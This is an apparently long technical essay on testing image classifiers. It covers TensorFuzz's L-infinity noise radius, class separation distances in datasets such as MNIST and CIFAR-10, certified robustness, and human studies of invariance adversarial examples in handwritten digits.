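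When the limit is measured from the seed, a mutant stays in the same box around that seed no matter how many successive mutations produced it. This matters particularly for TensorFuzz because it picks recently added inputs more often, which leads to long chains of mutations.

Demir and colleagues also measure distance from the original input, but they use the limit to end the search. Their fuzzer changes the brightness, contrast or blur of small regions one after another, and stops once the distance reaches ε, which they say is to avoid unrealistic inputs. Stopping is practical for them because their fuzzer chooses each change deliberately. TensorFuzz adds random noise to every pixel at once, so in nearly every sequence at least one pixel would reach the limit at the first step and end the search.

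### What range clipping does to a digit

Most of an MNIST picture is black background, and range clipping leaves about half of it unchanged after one mutation. Further mutations shrink this share, but a pixel at 0 stays there whenever the noise is negative, and a lightened pixel can return to 0. As long as no pixel reaches the upper limit of the ball, the share at 0 is 1/2 after one generation, 3/8 after two and 5/16 after three, for any noise with a continuous distribution symmetric about 0. Over many generations, the upper limit matters as much as the lower one. A black pixel then moves between 0 and 0.4, spending equal time near each end, so its average is 0.2. A fully white pixel moves between 0.6 and 1, with an average of 0.8.

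The digit therefore fades and becomes speckled, with the average difference between ink and background dropping from 1 to 0.6. It should still be readable. A value confined to an interval 0.4 wide has a standard deviation of at most 0.2, and averaging over a patch of nine pixels with independent noise reduces this to at most 0.067, about a ninth of the remaining difference between a white patch and a black one. A bold stroke therefore remains easily visible. The limit would permit much worse, since it allows any background pixel to be at 0.4 right beside an ink pixel at 0.6.

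Range clipping prevents failures that no real picture could cause. A network might produce nonsense for a pixel value of 50, but nobody needs to fix that if its inputs always come from image files scaled from 0 to 1. But clipping doesn't ensure that the picture shows anything. If every pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, the result is television static, which clipping leaves unchanged. A tester who uses only plain white noise and range clipping therefore gets valid pixel values but has no basis for assigning a class.

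The need for a small-change rule is easier to see with text, which has no counterpart to the pixel limit. Odena and Goodfellow also fuzzed a language model that writes text one character at a time, by deleting, adding or substituting characters at random. Swapping one letter can turn one word into another, and a character whose code is off by one is no closer to the original than a character whose code is off by ten. They didn't have to claim that the mutated inputs kept their meaning, because they looked for outputs that were unwanted after any prompt, such as blacklisted words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz made the model produce six of the ten blacklisted words, while random search produced one.

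### Finding invalid numbers

Several of the failures that Odena and Goodfellow looked for can be detected without a true label. An invalid number, for example, is a fault regardless of what the picture shows. This is useful because faults in learning code are hard to detect when no oracle exists to check the learned parameters, as Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) point out in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*.

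Mathematical proof could in principle replace such tests, but Odena and Goodfellow mention two obstacles. ReluPlex, a program that proves properties of neural networks, needs too much computation for networks of practical size. Its proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they can miss faults that arise when a computer rounds its results.

TensorFuzz's first experiment used an MNIST classifier trained with a deliberately careless formula for the loss. One common mistake of this kind is to take the logarithm of a probability without checking for zero. With 32-bit numbers, the computer rounds a class's probability to zero when the class's score is more than about 104 below the highest. The logarithm is then minus infinity, and multiplying that by zero gives NaN ("not a number").

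The classifier reached 98% accuracy on validation data, and no MNIST image triggered a numerical error. TensorFuzz found an input that did in all 10 runs. Random search found none in 10 trials of 100,000 samples each. Odena and Goodfellow argue that a gradient-based search such as PGD would be hard to apply here, because no number is "nearly NaN" and the search would have no gradient to follow. They mention no L-infinity limit for this experiment, which didn't need one.

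### Comparing a network with its compressed copy

The second experiment does use the limit. Before installing a network on a phone, engineers often compress it by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The compressed copy should give the same answers as the original. Odena and Goodfellow trained an MNIST classifier with 32-bit numbers and made a copy with all weights and activations cut to 16 bits. The two networks agreed on all 10,000 test images.

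TensorFuzz then searched inside an L-infinity ball of radius 0.4 around individual test images, using the 32-bit network's activations as coverage. For 70% of these images, it found a picture on which the networks disagreed. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements.

The 70% figure is rough. The accompanying chart shows 10 runs, and if those were the only runs, 70% means seven images out of ten. The standard 95% confidence interval for that result is about 35% to 93%.

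The two networks probably disagree somewhere in nearly every one of these balls. Truncating a number to the usual 16-bit format changes it by less than about one part in a thousand, so the networks should disagree only where the two highest scores are almost tied. On a straight line from a correctly classified digit to an altered copy that both networks misclassify, each network changes its answer at some point. Unless they change at exactly the same point, they disagree in between. Ordinary MNIST networks misclassify most digits after an FGSM step of 0.25, so a ball of radius 0.4, on the same scale, should contain many such lines. The runs that found no disagreement therefore don't prove that the networks agree throughout those balls.

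TensorFuzz also draws its noise at random, but it did much better than random search because it selects among its mutants. The linear score from the previous section illustrates the effect of selection. It has 784 weights of 0.01, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel changes the score by about 0.028. A fuzzer that made 100 mutants in each of ten generations and always kept the one with the highest score would raise the score by about 0.70, ignoring clipping. If a random search instead drew 1,000 mutants directly from the seed, each with as much noise as ten generations add in total, the best mutant would raise the score by only about 0.29.

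TensorFuzz's search is less directed than that, since it keeps any mutant with unusual activations instead of pushing one score upwards. Still, its mutants lie between random noise and a worst-case perturbation. The calculation that a stroke survives independent noise is less reliable for them than for a single random draw, because selection can favour patterns that affect the network, and some of those may also affect what people see.

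The experiment also doesn't show how much of TensorFuzz's advantage came from selection, because Odena and Goodfellow don't specify how far the random search moved from the seeds. If the random search added one round of noise to each seed while TensorFuzz accumulated many, the random search's pictures stayed closer to the originals, and distance alone might explain part of the advantage. Other researchers later studied the same kind of fault. *DiffChaser* (2019) presents a tool specifically for finding disagreements between networks, and *DeepHunter* reports four times as many quantization defects as TensorFuzz on MobileNet, a network designed for phones.

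### Whether a disagreement needs a true label

When two networks classify the same image differently, at most one can be right, whether the image still shows the seed's digit, now shows another, or is only static, in which case both are wrong. TensorFuzz can therefore record a disagreement as a fault of the compression without knowing the true label. The claim that the image keeps its class affects only whether the fault is worth investigating.

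Odena and Goodfellow gave much the same reason for staying near the seeds, where inputs "nearly all have unambiguous class semantics". They found disagreements about garbage with no true class less interesting. Their claim is weaker than the usual assumption in testing, that a mutant keeps its seed's class. A mutant that has turned from a clear 3 into a clear 5 has an unambiguous class, so it is still a good test of the compression, though a bad test of accuracy. An engineer needs the seed's label to tell which of the two networks made the mistake.

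The TensorFuzz paper also calls the disagreements real errors that could have occurred in use. No disagreement occurred in 10,000 ordinary test images, so the rate on such images is below about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. The images that TensorFuzz found have noise over the whole picture, unlike a clean scan of a handwritten digit. They matter more for applications with noisy cameras or where somebody may tamper with the input.

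Neither claim about classes is based on a test with people. The 2018 paper reports no experiment in which anyone labelled the mutants, and the abstract of the 2019 version that Odena and Goodfellow wrote with Olsson and Andersen mentions none. The word "plausibly" is fair, because the evidence consists of a reasonable expectation and a few printed examples.

### The scale of the 0.4 radius

Odena and Goodfellow don't state whether the pixels in the quantization experiment ran from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. The README file that Odena and Goodfellow supplied with their code lists a quantization example but gives no pixel range either. The question therefore remains open, and it changes the size of the noise by a factor of two:

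| | If pixels run from 0 to 1 | If pixels run from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius in grey levels | 102 | 51 |
| Radius on a 0-to-1 scale | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Smallest remaining difference between a black and a white pixel, on a 0-to-1 scale | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Generations from black to white if the limit applied to the parent | 3 | 5 |

The customary MNIST radius of 0.3, used by Mądry and colleagues, is 76.5 grey levels. The TensorFuzz radius is either a third larger or a third smaller, depending on the pixel range. The assumption that an input keeps its class is more doubtful at the larger radius, because people have deliberately altered digits within 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale so that they read as different digits. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the pixel range in the source code before copying the radius.

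## How far apart the classes lie in image datasets

One way to check a radius without new human labels is to see whether the balls around two pictures from different classes overlap. If they do, some noisy picture lies in both balls, and the tester's rule gives it two labels. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close pictures from different classes come in four datasets. They wanted to know whether a classifier must lose accuracy on ordinary pictures to resist attacks, as others had argued. A loss would be unavoidable if pictures from different classes were almost the same.

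### Finding the closest pair

For each training image, Yang and colleagues searched for the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the L-infinity norm. They then did the same from each test image to the training images. They used an exact search, since an approximate one can miss the closest pair and make the classes look further apart than they are. On a scale of 0 to 1, the smallest distances were:

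| Dataset | Attack radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Half of that distance | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. The attack radii are the ones Yang and colleagues used. For MNIST, the more common radius is 0.3, which is also below half the smallest distance, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) note in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) repeated the CIFAR-10 measurement on the training and test images together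 and got 0.211765, which is 54 grey levels.

Two of the figures depend on Yang and colleagues leaving some images out. They removed three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN: a very noisy image and both copies of a picture labelled once as 1 and once as 5. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed two noisy images and three pictures that appear under both the cat and dog labels. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between classes would be zero. The duplicates are labelling mistakes more than evidence about cats and dogs, but a tester who uses one as a seed may have the wrong expected answer before adding any noise.

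The MNIST distances are large because the digits are nearly black and white, so two pictures are almost 1 apart if even one pixel has ink in one and none in the other. The average distance from a training digit to its nearest neighbour in another class is 0.990. Shifting a digit by one pixel can move it just as far, so these distances don't show how different two digits look.

### When two balls overlap

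Let D be the L-infinity distance between two images x and z. The balls of radius ε around them share a point exactly when ε is at least D/2. The picture halfway between them, (x + z)/2, differs from each by at most D/2 at any pixel, so it lies in both balls once ε reaches D/2. Conversely, if some picture w lies in both balls, the triangle inequality gives

D ≤ ‖x − w‖∞ + ‖w − z‖∞ ≤ 2ε.

Range clipping doesn't prevent the overlap, because the average of two permitted pixel values is also permitted.

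If x is a 3 and z is a 5, the tester's rule labels the halfway picture both "3" and "5". Whatever people would call the picture, at least one of these labels is wrong, so at least one of the balls contains a picture whose true label differs from its seed's.

For the closest MNIST pair, D is 0.737. The balls don't meet at ε = 0.3, where 2ε is 0.6, but they overlap at ε = 0.4, where 2ε is 0.8. For example, if the pixel where the two digits differ most is 0 in one and 0.737 in the other, an image in both balls at ε = 0.4 can have any value from 0.337 to 0.4 at that pixel. The tester's assumption therefore fails for at least one MNIST training digit at a radius of 0.4.

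This doesn't quite rule out TensorFuzz's radius, even if its pixels ran from 0 to 1. TensorFuzz started from test images, and the smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class is 0.812, while an overlap needs a distance of 0.8 or less. The distance from a training digit to its nearest neighbour in another class averages 0.990 and can't exceed 1, so at most about 5% of training digits can have such a neighbour within 0.8.

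In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji (2019) extended this reasoning from single pairs to whole datasets and calculated the smallest error any classifier must make when an adversary can move each example within a neighbourhood. Yang and colleagues note that this minimum is zero for standard datasets at typical radii.

### A classifier that is right on every ball

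Yang and colleagues also proved, conversely, that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier gives every point in every ball its seed's label. One such classifier, g, assigns x to the class i with the smallest dᵢ(x), where dᵢ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest member of class i.

To see that it works, take an input x from class y and move it by at most r to x′. Since x belongs to class y, the distance from x′ to class y is at most r. Now take any member z of another class. It is at least 2r from x, and x′ is at most r from x, so the triangle inequality puts z at least r from x′. No other class is closer than y, so g still answers y. (A tie is possible if both distances are exactly r. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues avoid it by requiring the classes to be more than 2r apart.)

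If noise changes each pixel of an MNIST training digit by at most 0.3, the altered digit is at most 0.3 in L-infinity distance from a training digit of its own class and at least 0.437 from every training digit of any other class.

The proof works because moving the input by δ changes each distance dᵢ by at most δ. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the change in its input, so each dᵢ is 1-Lipschitz. The outputs of ordinary networks change much faster in response to small changes to the input. Yang and colleagues estimated an average Lipschitz constant of 426 for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified every test image under a PGD attack at 0.031. TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the output within the ball, reduced the constant to 13 and raised accuracy under the same attack to 48.58%.

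The theorem doesn't provide a way to learn g, and constructing g requires knowing the members of every class in advance. When Yang and colleagues included the CIFAR-10 test images in a network's training data, it classified 99.99% of them correctly under attack. Their best result without training on the test images was 52.32%. A network can therefore fit the balls around a known set of images, but it has trouble doing the same for new images. Network size may also be an obstacle. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) gives a bound on the size needed to cover whole classes, which may have infinitely many members, and this bound grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

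### The pictures between the samples

In the theorem, g counts as accurate because it gives every point in a ball the label of that ball's seed. The proof relies on the assumption that people would also give those points the seed's label, which is what the tester wanted to check.

Along the straight line of images from one digit of the closest MNIST pair to the other, people stop seeing the first digit at some point. The line is 0.737 long, and the balls of radius 0.3 around its ends cover all but the middle 0.137. The tester's assumption holds only if every change in what people see happens in that gap, which is less than a fifth of the line. We can't tell from the measured distance whether this is true, because MNIST contains only the two ends of the line. Half the distance between two seeds is therefore an upper limit on the radius that can be safe for both, and the safe radius may be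 much smaller.

A control experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that passing the overlap test means little. They gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that images from different classes are further apart than images from the same class. But the random labels still pass the test at the radii in their table, since 0.231 is more than 2 × 0.1 and 0.125 is more than 2 × 0.031. So, by the theorem, there is also a classifier that gives every point in each of these balls the ball's random label.

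On CIFAR-10, the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones, so it hardly depended on the labels. It mostly reflects how sparsely 50,000 photographs are spread over a 3,072-dimensional space.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on finite datasets don't guarantee a perfect classifier for all the pictures the classes might contain. They expect close pairs to be rare enough not to turn up in test sets. That is reasonable for real photographs, but a test generator makes artificial pictures, which can lie in the gaps between the samples.

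Siedel and colleagues nevertheless use half the smallest distance as the limit for random test noise. On CIFAR-10 this is 27 grey levels, more than three times the customary 8. Their score is the relative change in accuracy,

(accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise) / accuracy without noise,

so a model that drops from 90% to 81% scores −0.1. They call any such loss avoidable in principle, because the balls of different classes don't overlap. They also concede that uniform noise ignores the growing uncertainty about an input's class as it moves away from the seed. Their radius rules out contradictory labels, but they didn't ask people whether the noisy photographs kept their class.

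*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) takes this uncertainty into account. Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some inputs could belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun calculate that certified accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate, cannot exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10. Existing methods had reached 62.84% by 2023. The radius for these figures must be smaller than 8/255, since the record at 8/255 was 40.06% in 2021. Yang and colleagues would allow 100% because they count only the images in the dataset, while Zhang and Sun also model how the classes are distributed around their boundaries. The true limit depends on how people would label images that lie between classes.

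### Certificates

Computing a certificate, the proof that a predicted label is constant throughout a ball, takes no human judgement. One common method uses the margin M, the difference between a model's highest class score and its second highest. Suppose each score is L-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm. Noise of size δ can then lower the highest score by at most Lδ and raise any other by at most Lδ. The prediction cannot change as long as 2Lδ is less than M, so the certified radius is

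M / (2L).

If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.3, noise smaller than 0.3 cannot change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used the corresponding formula for the L2 norm, M / (√2 L).

The classifier g has such a certificate. If its scores are the negative distances −dᵢ(x), L is 1 and the margin at any image in the dataset is at least 2r, which gives a radius of r. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues showed that a small neural network can do this calculation with one hidden unit per image, which measures the input's distance from that image. The network has a certificate for every image it stores, but we can't infer from this how well it classifies new ones.

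An ordinary network has a Lipschitz constant too, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit that is usually far too high. For one normally trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their limit was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant, which makes the certified radius about 40 times smaller than it could be. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constants are at most 1 and train them to produce large margins. Certifying a prediction then takes only one run of the network.

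The two main alternatives are verifiers and randomized smoothing. A verifier treats the network and the ball as a system of constraints and searches for a proof. Doing this exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so faster verifiers sometimes return "unknown". Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and Zhang and colleagues note that it becomes useless for fairly large L-infinity radii when the input has many pixels.

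### Certified networks in 2026

Researchers still certify at the customary radii. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant have the best results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). In 2021, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues raised certified accuracy at that radius on CIFAR-10 from 33.30% to 40.06% by improving the training of a network built from L-infinity distances.

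More training images raise certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding from Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. They also know of no transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

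A tester also needs to check which norm a certificate uses. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph with a certified L2 radius of about 0.24, while a normally trained network changes its answer at an L2 distance of about 0.07. Because the image has 3,072 coordinates, the certified radius guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.24/√3072 ≈ 0.0043, about one grey level.

The software that computes certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one program uncovered serious faults. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius.

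Even a correct certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays wrong throughout the certified ball. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by checking the prediction against the input's label, but on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a certificate can still guarantee the prediction "3" for images that people no longer read as a 3.

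## Handwritten digits that change class inside the ball

MNIST doesn't include the images that lie between its digits, so researchers have to ask people which class those images belong to. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST test digits within a fixed L-infinity radius, trying to turn each one into a different digit, and asked 40 people to classify the results. At a radius of 0.4 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, one of the researchers changed the class of 88% of the digits by hand. The team used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist attacks at such large radii.

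### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

An ordinary adversarial example reveals a model that is too sensitive, since its prediction changes although the true label does not. An invariance adversarial example reveals a model that isn't sensitive enough. With f for the predicted label and O for the true one, as before, an altered version x′ of a correctly classified seed x is an invariance adversarial example if

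f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

and O(x′) is a proper class, not the garbage class. If people read the seed as a 3 and the altered picture as a 5, and the model answers "3" both times, the altered picture qualifies.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea without limiting the size of the change. They built a network that can run backwards, from its internal numbers to a picture. They combined the class scores of one ImageNet photograph with the remaining internal numbers of another, then computed the corresponding picture. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. They attributed much of the problem to the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using more evidence than it needs. In one experiment,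 every training digit had an extra pixel whose position indicated its class. A standard network made no errors on the training digits but misclassified 74% of test digits without the extra pixel.

Tramèr and colleagues look only at the predicted label, so they added the limit ε to keep the task from being trivial. Without it, one could start with an 8 and pick any real digit that the model mistakes for an 8.

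Nobody can compute ε\*(x), the distance from a seed x to the nearest picture of another class, because O is human judgement. But the distance from x to any picture that people assign to another class is an upper bound on ε\*(x).

### Moving one digit towards another

The automated search started from 100 random test digits. For each one, it took training digits of other classes and made variants by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 pixels, slanting them up to 20% and resizing them up to 50%. These transformations should not change a digit's class. They help the search find a variant that overlaps the test digit as closely as possible, which matters because under the L-infinity norm, a stroke moved one pixel to the side counts as a completely different stroke. For the L-infinity version, Tramèr and colleagues also chose the target class in advance, such as a 7 or a 4 for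 every 1, because the results were more convincing.

The search then moved each pixel of the seed towards the same pixel of the target, by at most ε. For pure black (0) and white (1) pixels, the results are:

| Pixel | Seed | Target | Result at ε = 0.3 | Result at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink in both digits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ink only in the target | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ink only in the seed | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
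| Background in both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At any radius below 0.5, the old ink that should disappear stays brighter than the new ink, so adding a stroke is easier than removing one. A new stroke at 0.4 on a black background is plainly visible, and additions alone can turn a 1 into a 7 or a 4. The old ink is brighter than the new by 0.4 at a radius of 0.3, but only by 0.2 at a radius of 0.4, which may be one reason the larger radius worked so much better.

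This search took minutes per digit and didn't always find the best alteration, so Tramèr and colleagues also built an image editor that enforces the limit on every pixel. One of them used it to alter 50 random test digits until each seemed to belong to another class.

### What 40 people saw

Each of the 40 evaluators classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on the same new label. The unaltered digits caused hardly any disagreement: everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100, and over 90% of evaluators agreed on each of the other two. The alterations changed the true label in these shares of cases:

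| Method | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

These figures are success rates for deliberate attempts, so they are lower limits on the share of digits that have another class somewhere in their ball. A better search might succeed where these failed. With 50 digits, the 95% confidence interval for the 88% figure is about 76% to 95%, so at a radius of 0.4 the tester's assumption fails for most MNIST digits. Checking whether balls around training digits of different classes overlap could have revealed this for at most about 5% of training digits. At a radius of 0.3, no such balls overlap, yet about a quarter of the digits altered by hand changed class.

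The 21% figure is less certain than it looks. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) reported what seems to be the same experiment at 0.3 in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They also give 21% in a table, but write in the text that people agreed on a new label for 14 of the 100 digits and on the old label for 74. Probably 21 digits had a new most common answer, and only 14 of those reached the 70% threshold. The counts for a search that limited the number of changed pixels instead support this explanation. The 2019 paper reports 48 digits changed, 34 unchanged and 18 undecided, which add up to 100, while the 2020 paper reports 55, 34 and 18, which add up to 107. The 88% figure is not affected, because the 2020 text explicitly applies the threshold to it.

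A tester should also count the digits that people can't agree on. If 74 of the 100 clearly kept their old label at a radius of 0.3, the other 26 did not, whether or not people agreed on a new label. Jacobsen and colleagues add that some pairs of classes are easier to turn into each other than others, which makes it hard to choose one radius for the whole dataset.

### A certified network that agrees with the old label

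In 2019 H. Zhang, Chen and colleagues published a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on the MNIST test digits at a radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 of their automated alterations at 0.4, including the unsuccessful ones. Its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, in line with the certificates, but matched the evaluators' labels only 63% of the time (60% in the introduction to their paper). On the 50 digits altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits.

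People changed their label for 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of those made by hand. A tester who copied the seed's label onto every altered digit would therefore be right 63% and 12% of the time, respectively, the same as the network, because both give every digit in the ball the same class.

The certificates themselves are correct, but the 87% is an accuracy under attack only if the true label is constant in each ball too.

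### Why a larger training radius made models worse

Tramèr and colleagues also tested other models on the altered digits that people had relabelled. Two of these models came from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). The ABS model learns what each class of digit looks like and picks the class most likely to have produced the input. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding each pixel to black or white. The last two columns below show accuracy under ordinary attacks, where the seed's label counts as correct.

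| Model | Agrees with people, ε = 0.3 | Agrees with people, ε = 0.4 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 33% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| Trained with PGD at 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 92% | 7% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% | 77% | 60% |

The two models that best resist ordinary attacks at a radius of 0.3 never gave the new label at that radius. The ordinary network's labels matched people's labels more often at 0.4 than at 0.3, because a larger change is more likely to alter a model's output.

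The figures for 0.3 come from only 21 relabelled digits, so 33% means seven digits. In the 2019 experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, the ordinary network also got every relabelled L-infinity digit wrong, so the ordinary network's advantage at 0.3 may depend on which network one picks.

A second experiment is better evidence that the training caused the difference. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to train networks of the same design at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the radius, the less often the network agreed with people about the altered digits.

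Part of the reason is that PGD training teaches a network to give the seed's label to every picture in the ball, and a larger ball contains more pictures for which that label is wrong. There must be another cause, because even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one, and few digits are likely to change class within that distance. Training at a small radius presumably makes a network ignore faint strokes, including some slightly stronger than those the training covered. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on digits altered by 0.3 or more, but its resistance to ordinary attacks did not extend that far, and its accuracy under PGD at 0.3 was only 6%.

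A network trained with some wrong labels still classifies 99% of real digits correctly, partly because the training data never contradicts those labels. MNIST digits are all centred and straightened, and none lies in the part of a ball where the class changes. The network also needs features that predict the class of real digits and remain predictive after large changes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In handwriting generally, this count should be a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and changes of 0.4 barely affect it.

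They illustrate the problem with an invented task, simplified here. Each input has a coordinate x₁, equal to 0.5 or −0.5, whose sign is the true class. Another coordinate, x₂, is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the collected data. A model that uses only x₂ is right on almost all of this data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. Lowering x₁ by 0.6 turns the seed (0.5, 1) into (−0.1, 1), which belongs to the other class, but the model still gives the same answer.

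If the tester knows that some property should not matter, varying it during training can stop a network from relying on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits slightly before adding the PGD perturbation. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often, and high accuracy under attack became harder to reach at large radii, as expected if some of the required answers are wrong. Networks trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network on the altered digits.

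### Why a better distance is hard to find

In the L-infinity norm, a 3 shifted sideways by one pixel can be further from the original than a 3 that a faint stroke has turned into a 5. No choice of ε guarantees that a model classifies both images correctly, because a model that is stable only within a radius below ε\*(x) may still misclassify the shifted 3, and one that is stable within a larger radius labels the 5 as a 3.

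A distance aligned with human judgement, which puts every picture closer to its own class than to any other, would not have this defect. But the lemma by Tramèr and colleagues shows that such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, ten labelled pictures, one of each digit, would be enough to classify every other digit without training. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned, but it is useless for testing because computing it requires a perfect classifier.

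### Random noise and deliberate strokes

The results at 0.4 and Odena and Goodfellow's statement that nearly all inputs within 0.4 of their seeds have a clear class can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The statement is about most of the pictures in the ball, while the experiment with the image editor shows that the ball usually contains at least one picture of another digit. Random noise almost never produces such a picture, but someone who looks for one can find it.

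Suppose a digit would change class if 20 particular background pixels brightened to an average of 0.3, forming a faint stroke. A person could set those pixels to 0.4 in a few seconds with an image editor, but random noise would rarely produce the stroke. Uniform noise between −0.4 and 0.4, followed by range clipping, gives a black pixel an average brightness of 0.1. By the Chernoff bound, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, the probability that 20 such pixels average 0.3 or more is at most about one in a billion. Even if there were a thousand places where a stroke would create a new digit, the noise would produce one of those strokes in at most about one picture in a million.

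Tramèr and colleagues show the same contrast with photographs, using the L2 norm. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by 19 in this norm, and random noise with the same norm was imperceptible.

This calculation covers only the creation of a new digit. Noise can also make a digit unreadable, and neither paper reports having people label digits with random noise added. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues say only that people can "often" still recognise an MNIST digit with noise bounded by 0.3. TensorFuzz also selects among its mutants, so its pictures aren't purely random. If its pixels ran from −1 to 1, its radius was only 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, and Tramèr and colleagues didn't test people's judgement at that radius.

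### What rounding can restore

In a purely black-and-white picture, every pixel is 0 (black) or 1 (white). If every pixel changes by less than 0.5, the black ones stay below 0.5 and the white ones stay above it. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 then restores the original exactly, whether the change was random or deliberate.

But people can see a stroke with a brightness of 0.4 on a black background, while rounding at 0.5 removes it. Jacobsen and colleagues show an altered digit that people label differently from its original, although the two become identical after rounding, so a classifier that rounds its input first must give both the same label. Such a classifier resists L-infinity attacks very well, but invariance adversarial examples for it are easy to find. This probably explains much of Binary-ABS's result at a bound of 0.4, where its accuracy under attack was 60% but it agreed with people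 on only 8% of the relabelled digits.

The same distinction weakens an earlier defence of large radii. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy justified 0.25 on MNIST partly by noting that each pixel records roughly "ink" or "no ink". That is a good reason to think a program could recover the original digit from the noisy one, but the experiment with the image editor showed that at 0.3 a reader sometimes no longer sees the original digit.

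Real MNIST digits are not entirely black and white. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of the pixels are close to 0 and 8% close to 1. The remaining 10%, around 78 pixels per digit, have intermediate values, and some of these can cross 0.5 after a small change. Rounding therefore restores most of a real digit's pixels, but not necessarily all.

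At a radius of 0.5, noise can erase any digit completely, because every ball contains the same uniform grey picture. Carlini and colleagues conclude in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that no model can do better than random guessing at this radius. A model has to give the grey picture one label, which is correct only when the original image belongs to that class. On the MNIST test set, the best choice is "1", the most common digit, which is right about 11% of the time.

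At a radius just below 0.5, a program can recover a digit that a person can barely see. With a radius of 0.49, an attacker can raise every black pixel to 0.49 and lower every white one to 0.51. Rounding each pixel still recovers the digit perfectly, but a person sees an almost blank grey square, because ink and background differ by only about 5 grey levels out of 255.

### Large changes that leave the prediction the same

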